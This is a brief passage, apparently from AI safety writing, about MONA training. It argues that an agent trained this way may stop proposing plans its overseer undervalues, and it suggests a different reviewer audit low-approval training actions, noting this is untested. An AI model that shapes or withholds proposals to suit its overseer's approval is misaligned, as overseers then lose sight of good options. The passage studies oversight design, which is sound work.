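Training with MONA may teach an agent not to suggest plans that the overseer undervalues, so reviewing only the proposals it makes once in use would miss many of the good plans lost. Developers could instead keep a sample of the actions that received low approval during training and ask a different reviewer to look for good ones. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested this, so it is unknown how many good plans it would recover.
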